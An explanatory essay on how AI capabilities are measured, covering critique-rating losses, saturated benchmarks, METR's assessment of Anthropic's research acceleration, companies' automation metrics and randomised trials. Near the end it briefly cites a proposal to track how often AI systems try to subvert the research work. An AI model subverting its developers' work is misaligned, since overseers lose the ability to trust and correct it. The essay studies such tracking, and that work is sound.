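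*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how to turn such differences into a score. For each critique that the reference rater finds reasonably clear, the loss is a weighted sum of the gaps between the model's ratings and the human ones. The weights are 0.5 for the overall rating, 0.2 for centrality multiplied by strength, 0.1 each for clarity and correctness, and 0.05 each for two minor qualities. The loss uses the product of centrality and strength because people divide them up differently. For a critique of a voting system, one rater gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave 0.34 and 0.94, but the products are almost the same.

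In the Aunt Dahlia example, Opus 4's ratings for strength and correctness alone add 0.28 to its loss. By the same formula, two of the human raters of the voting critique differ by only about 0.06 in total. This isn't a typical comparison, since the Aunt Dahlia rating was one of the model's largest mistakes, but it shows how large a clear error is on this scale.

### Weak models or weak markers

The low marks on METR's tasks could mean that the models have poor judgement, or that the people marking them fail to recognise good work. The dataset of arguments may also have the second problem, because Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and the study uses Cooper's ratings as the standard for ranking models. A model with better philosophical judgement than Cooper would lose marks wherever Cooper was wrong, just as system B lost marks for the hidden cancers. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge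 that the ratings are partly subjective. They hid the source of each critique from the raters, but say that it was often obvious when an AI had written one.

If the models were judging better than the raters, however, a second look at the disagreements should often favour the models. Cooper reviewed the largest disagreements with the strongest AI raters, and when human raters differed widely, they discussed the reasons and could add a revised rating. This can correct oversights, but it won't help if a model's point is too subtle for the raters to appreciate even on reflection. The Aunt Dahlia mistake is different, because anyone can follow the argument and see that the model was wrong.

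When the task is to design tests, the METR researchers who mark the designs are also the intended users, so a design they can't use has failed at its immediate purpose. They could still reject a good idea because they don't see its value, as doctors might refuse a good treatment. But trying out a rejected test is cheaper and safer than trying out a rejected drug. METR could run some of the rejected designs and see whether the results predicted how models later behaved.

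Other evidence suggests that models had weaknesses in this kind of work. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task and prioritized the wrong information, although it solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. In its November summary, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only on verifiable tasks.

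The low marks of 2026 therefore probably reflect the models' weak judgement more than the markers' failure to recognise good judgement. Rising marks are also to be expected while models are still approaching the markers' level. The results would be much harder to interpret if a later model did better on everything people can check but worse at rating philosophical arguments. Its judgement might have declined, or it might have found faults that the human raters had missed, and its score would be the same either way.

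## Why test scores may come to matter less

METR could find out whether a rejected test design was any good by using it. People can judge more and more AI work this way, by what happens when somebody relies on it, so test scores may matter less.

The argument for relying less on test scores is that tests have become less informative while AI systems' abilities have become easier to observe in use. When Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in 2020, hardly anyone used language models for medical or legal work, so exam questions stood in for abilities that nobody could yet observe in use. Now companies use AI systems throughout their work. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products. Anthropic can therefore look at its own engineering to see what Claude can do. Meanwhile, many tests have become saturated, so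 they can no longer show that a system lacks an ability.

The last step is the weakest. Anyone at Anthropic can watch Claude work, but measuring how much difference it makes is much harder, and most attempts so far come from the companies that sell these systems.

### Tests that rule nothing out

Many safety tests try to rule out a dangerous ability. A developer picks tasks that any system with that ability should be able to do, so a model that fails them presumably lacks it. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the tasks are usually easier than the harmful activity.

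Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass a test for it 99% of the time. How much the developer learns from the result then depends on how often models without the ability also pass.

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 69% |
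| 50% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 95% | 2% | 10% |

In the bottom row, almost every model passes, so a pass leaves the developer's estimate at about 10%, where it started. The developer has no evidence that the model is dangerous, but it can no longer rule that out.

Anthropic has had this problem with AI research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI.

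In February 2026, Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence. Too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included the results of its own tests.

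By August, tests were less able to fill that gap. Benzinga reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company became less confident in this judgement because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the company's report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public statement that the factor was below two sounded more certain than it was.

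### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had seen the private version because Anthropic had invited it to the company. A small METR team, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, spent eleven weeks there, finishing in late October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

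METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, a range based on its judgement of all the evidence. The main published calculation gives 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the best-known measurement of AI's effect on real research is largely a combination of test scores. METR notes that the benchmarks in the index are increasingly saturated. Different ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks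 than other developers do.

A small error in the score at the boundary between the two periods can greatly change how much progress seems to have sped up. Suppose a company's best score rose by 10 points a year for 19 months and then by 19 points in the next 12 months. Recent progress would seem 1.9 times as fast as earlier progress. But if the best model at the end of the first period should have scored three points higher, the earlier rate would rise to almost 12 points a year and the later gain would fall to 16 points, so recent progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

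In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the scores of public models alone. The scores of newer, unreleased models don't fit that explanation, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Any such percentage is a judgement, because nobody can observe Anthropic doing the same research without Claude.

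Readers can't check much of that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

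### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She also argues that AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double overall progress.

Overall progress combines growth in training compute, which contributes *c* per year, with improvements in algorithms, which contribute *s*. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the overall rate requires algorithmic progress to rise from *s* to *c* + 2*s*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as fast. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 therefore fits a past in which compute contributed between half as much as algorithms and the same amount. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

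Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so if computing power doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

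The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak evidence because both numbers are very uncertain. For example, if labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same speed-up in algorithms would need only 2.8 to 5.2 times as much labour.

### Companies' own measures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs, along with figures on oversight and computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

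IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated its level of automation on a scale proposed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works entirely alone. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached level 5, but AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of it.

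Claude models therefore rated Claude's contribution. If AI led 20% of the work and collaborated on another 70%, a rater that mistook one in ten collaborative tasks for AI-led ones would raise the published figure to 27%. The same error is unlikely to explain the rise since February, because if collaboration was already common then, the error would have pushed February's figure well above 1%. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, unless the rater rated newer models more favorably.

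OpenAI has published a different measure, which compares the work its agents do with the time its people spend on research. For each day people spend, the agents now do more than three days' worth of work, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI also classified what agents do at each stage of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the results. Agents did more at several stages between January and August but seldom did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

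The work that people still do limits how much agents can speed up a project. Suppose people do the planning, which takes 20% of the project's time, and agents do everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes 28% of its former time, so it finishes about 3.6 times as fast. If agents did their part instantly, it would still finish only five times as fast. Counting the agents' output would give a much larger figure than the project's actual speedup.

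Lines of code are an even looser measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company's securities filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level, Infobae reported in October. METR estimates that the models improved about twice as fast.

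Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic once reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that this could mean AI is as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour, and considers a benefit that large very unlikely.

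### Benchmark horizons and daily work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with AI companies' internal data. METR's tasks are too short to measure the strongest models' time horizons well, so he estimated them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as in Google's.

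Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, based on the estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on 1 September. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare estimates and internal results for the same models.

Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete, perhaps because the data don't exist or the idea is wrong. Benchmark designers try to remove them. If 15% of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, a system would have to solve 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling used earlier, this alone would make the 80% horizon a fifth as long and the 50% horizon two-thirds as long. If more than 20% were impossible, no system could have an 80% horizon.

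Naam lists impossible tasks among several criticisms of the comparison. Even after a correction by a factor of five, OpenAI's gap would still be more than sixfold. Part of the remaining gap probably reflects the difference between tidy and messy tasks, which METR itself has warned about. Anyone planning to give real projects to an AI agent should expect much less than the benchmark horizon suggests.

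Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to assess. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But Help Net Security notes that OpenAI's researchers had been giving agents more complex work. If people save the harder tasks of a given length for better models, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the models' ability.

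### Trials that compare people with and without AI

Randomised trials provide the missing comparison by assigning access to AI at random. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. A commenter in a forum thread started by wunan cites this result as a reason to doubt surveys in which AI users report working two or three times as fast. The tools have improved greatly since the trial, so it is weaker evidence about current AI than about the reliability of such surveys.

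A larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. Language models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires practical skill. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a linked set of tasks in a real laboratory, using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

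So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. It would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. Results on single tasks are more informative. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they didn't help at all.

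The participants did their work in the summer of 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Several generations of models have appeared since. Repeating the trial for each of them would be expensive, and developers would already have replaced the models tested by the time the results came out. As people come to rely on AI, participants willing to work without it may also become harder to find.

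### Dangerous abilities and sudden changes

Developers can't wait for trials like this before every release. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons. Since September, it had treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached a lower threshold, which covers existing weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden change in advance.

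A gradual improvement could look sudden in a project with many steps, because gains on each step multiply. If a model's success rate on each of the ten steps in a harmful project rises from 70% to 95%, its success rate on the whole project rises from 3% to 60%. Testers who measured each step would have some warning. A further rise to 99.5% on each step would take success on the whole project from 60% to 95%, but would look negligible on a saturated test of single steps.

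Observing a model's real effects can't replace testing for dangerous abilities, because the first clear evidence of such an ability might be an attack. Trials with harmless stand-in tasks are safer, but they are slow, and somebody still has to decide which tasks resemble the dangerous one. Harder tests, cautious assumptions and safeguards that don't depend on precise measurement are therefore all still necessary.

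Even when effects can be observed safely, the evidence can arrive late. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

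### What benchmarks can still show

Benchmarks are fast, and anyone with access to a model can run them under the same conditions. They can also isolate one cause at a time. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives a list of uses that go well beyond ranking models:

| Question | Examples of tests or evidence |
|---|---|
| Can AI do a whole job? | Real freelance projects; a café that an AI agent owns and runs |
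| Is AI improving where it will next have large economic effects? | Tests of hacking and computer use |
| Is the gap between leading and trailing developers the same in every field? | Tests in neglected fields as well as popular ones like coding |
| Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together? | The Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Can AI do AI research? | Tests of separate parts of the research process |
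| Can AI learn from repeated attempts? | A long strategic board game, played again and again |
| How much does longer thinking help? | The same tasks with different computing budgets |
| Do trained skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks? | Puzzles from an undisclosed game; software in rare programming languages |
| Can AI come up with new ideas? | FrontierMath: Open Problems |

AI systems play the board game reasonably well at the first attempt, but so far have improved little or not at all with repetition. If a later system did improve, its score before release would no longer be an upper limit on what it might do after weeks of practice. Records of everyday use would hardly reveal such learning, because a rise in success could also come from clearer instructions or from a change in the tasks people assign.

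An AI agent owns the café, which has real customers, so it is hardly a benchmark in the traditional sense. Epoch AI expects more work of this kind to take the form of repeated case studies. Tests like this come closer to measuring real effects, but they share the drawbacks of such measurements. A café can lose money because of bad weather or a poor location, and one café is a very small sample.

Epoch AI accepts that the traditional recipe for benchmarks no longer works. Its essay on classic benchmarks describes this recipe as short text questions that are easy to mark and on which human experts beat AI. Dropping any one of these features still leaves plenty to test, but testing it takes more time and money. The extra effort can make a test last longer. Epoch AI elsewhere gives the example of GPQA, a science test for which experts in different fields tried each other's questions. GPQA lasted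 about two years, even though reasoning models arrived during that time. A test released today might not last as long, since models now improve faster.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The magazine gives two examples of their influence. In 1987, the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods on a US defence agency's speech-recognition test, which helped dry up funding for years. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the deep learning boom.

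Both tests had this effect because rival researchers could run their programs on the same data, see at once which did better, and copy the winner's methods. The tests didn't have to measure intelligence for this to work. Rivals can't use a company's estimate of its own productivity this way, because they can't test their own systems in the same company.

Researchers have proposed better measures of real use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking, among other things, how researchers spend their time, how much of a company's research budget goes to capital rather than labour, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work. Several of these would be harder to inflate than lines of code. But they also respond to hiring, prices and management decisions, so they can change even when AI has not.

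Most of the data would have to come from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, warns that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and monitor measures like the 26% figure. How useful this is to everyone else will depend on what the evaluators are free to publish.
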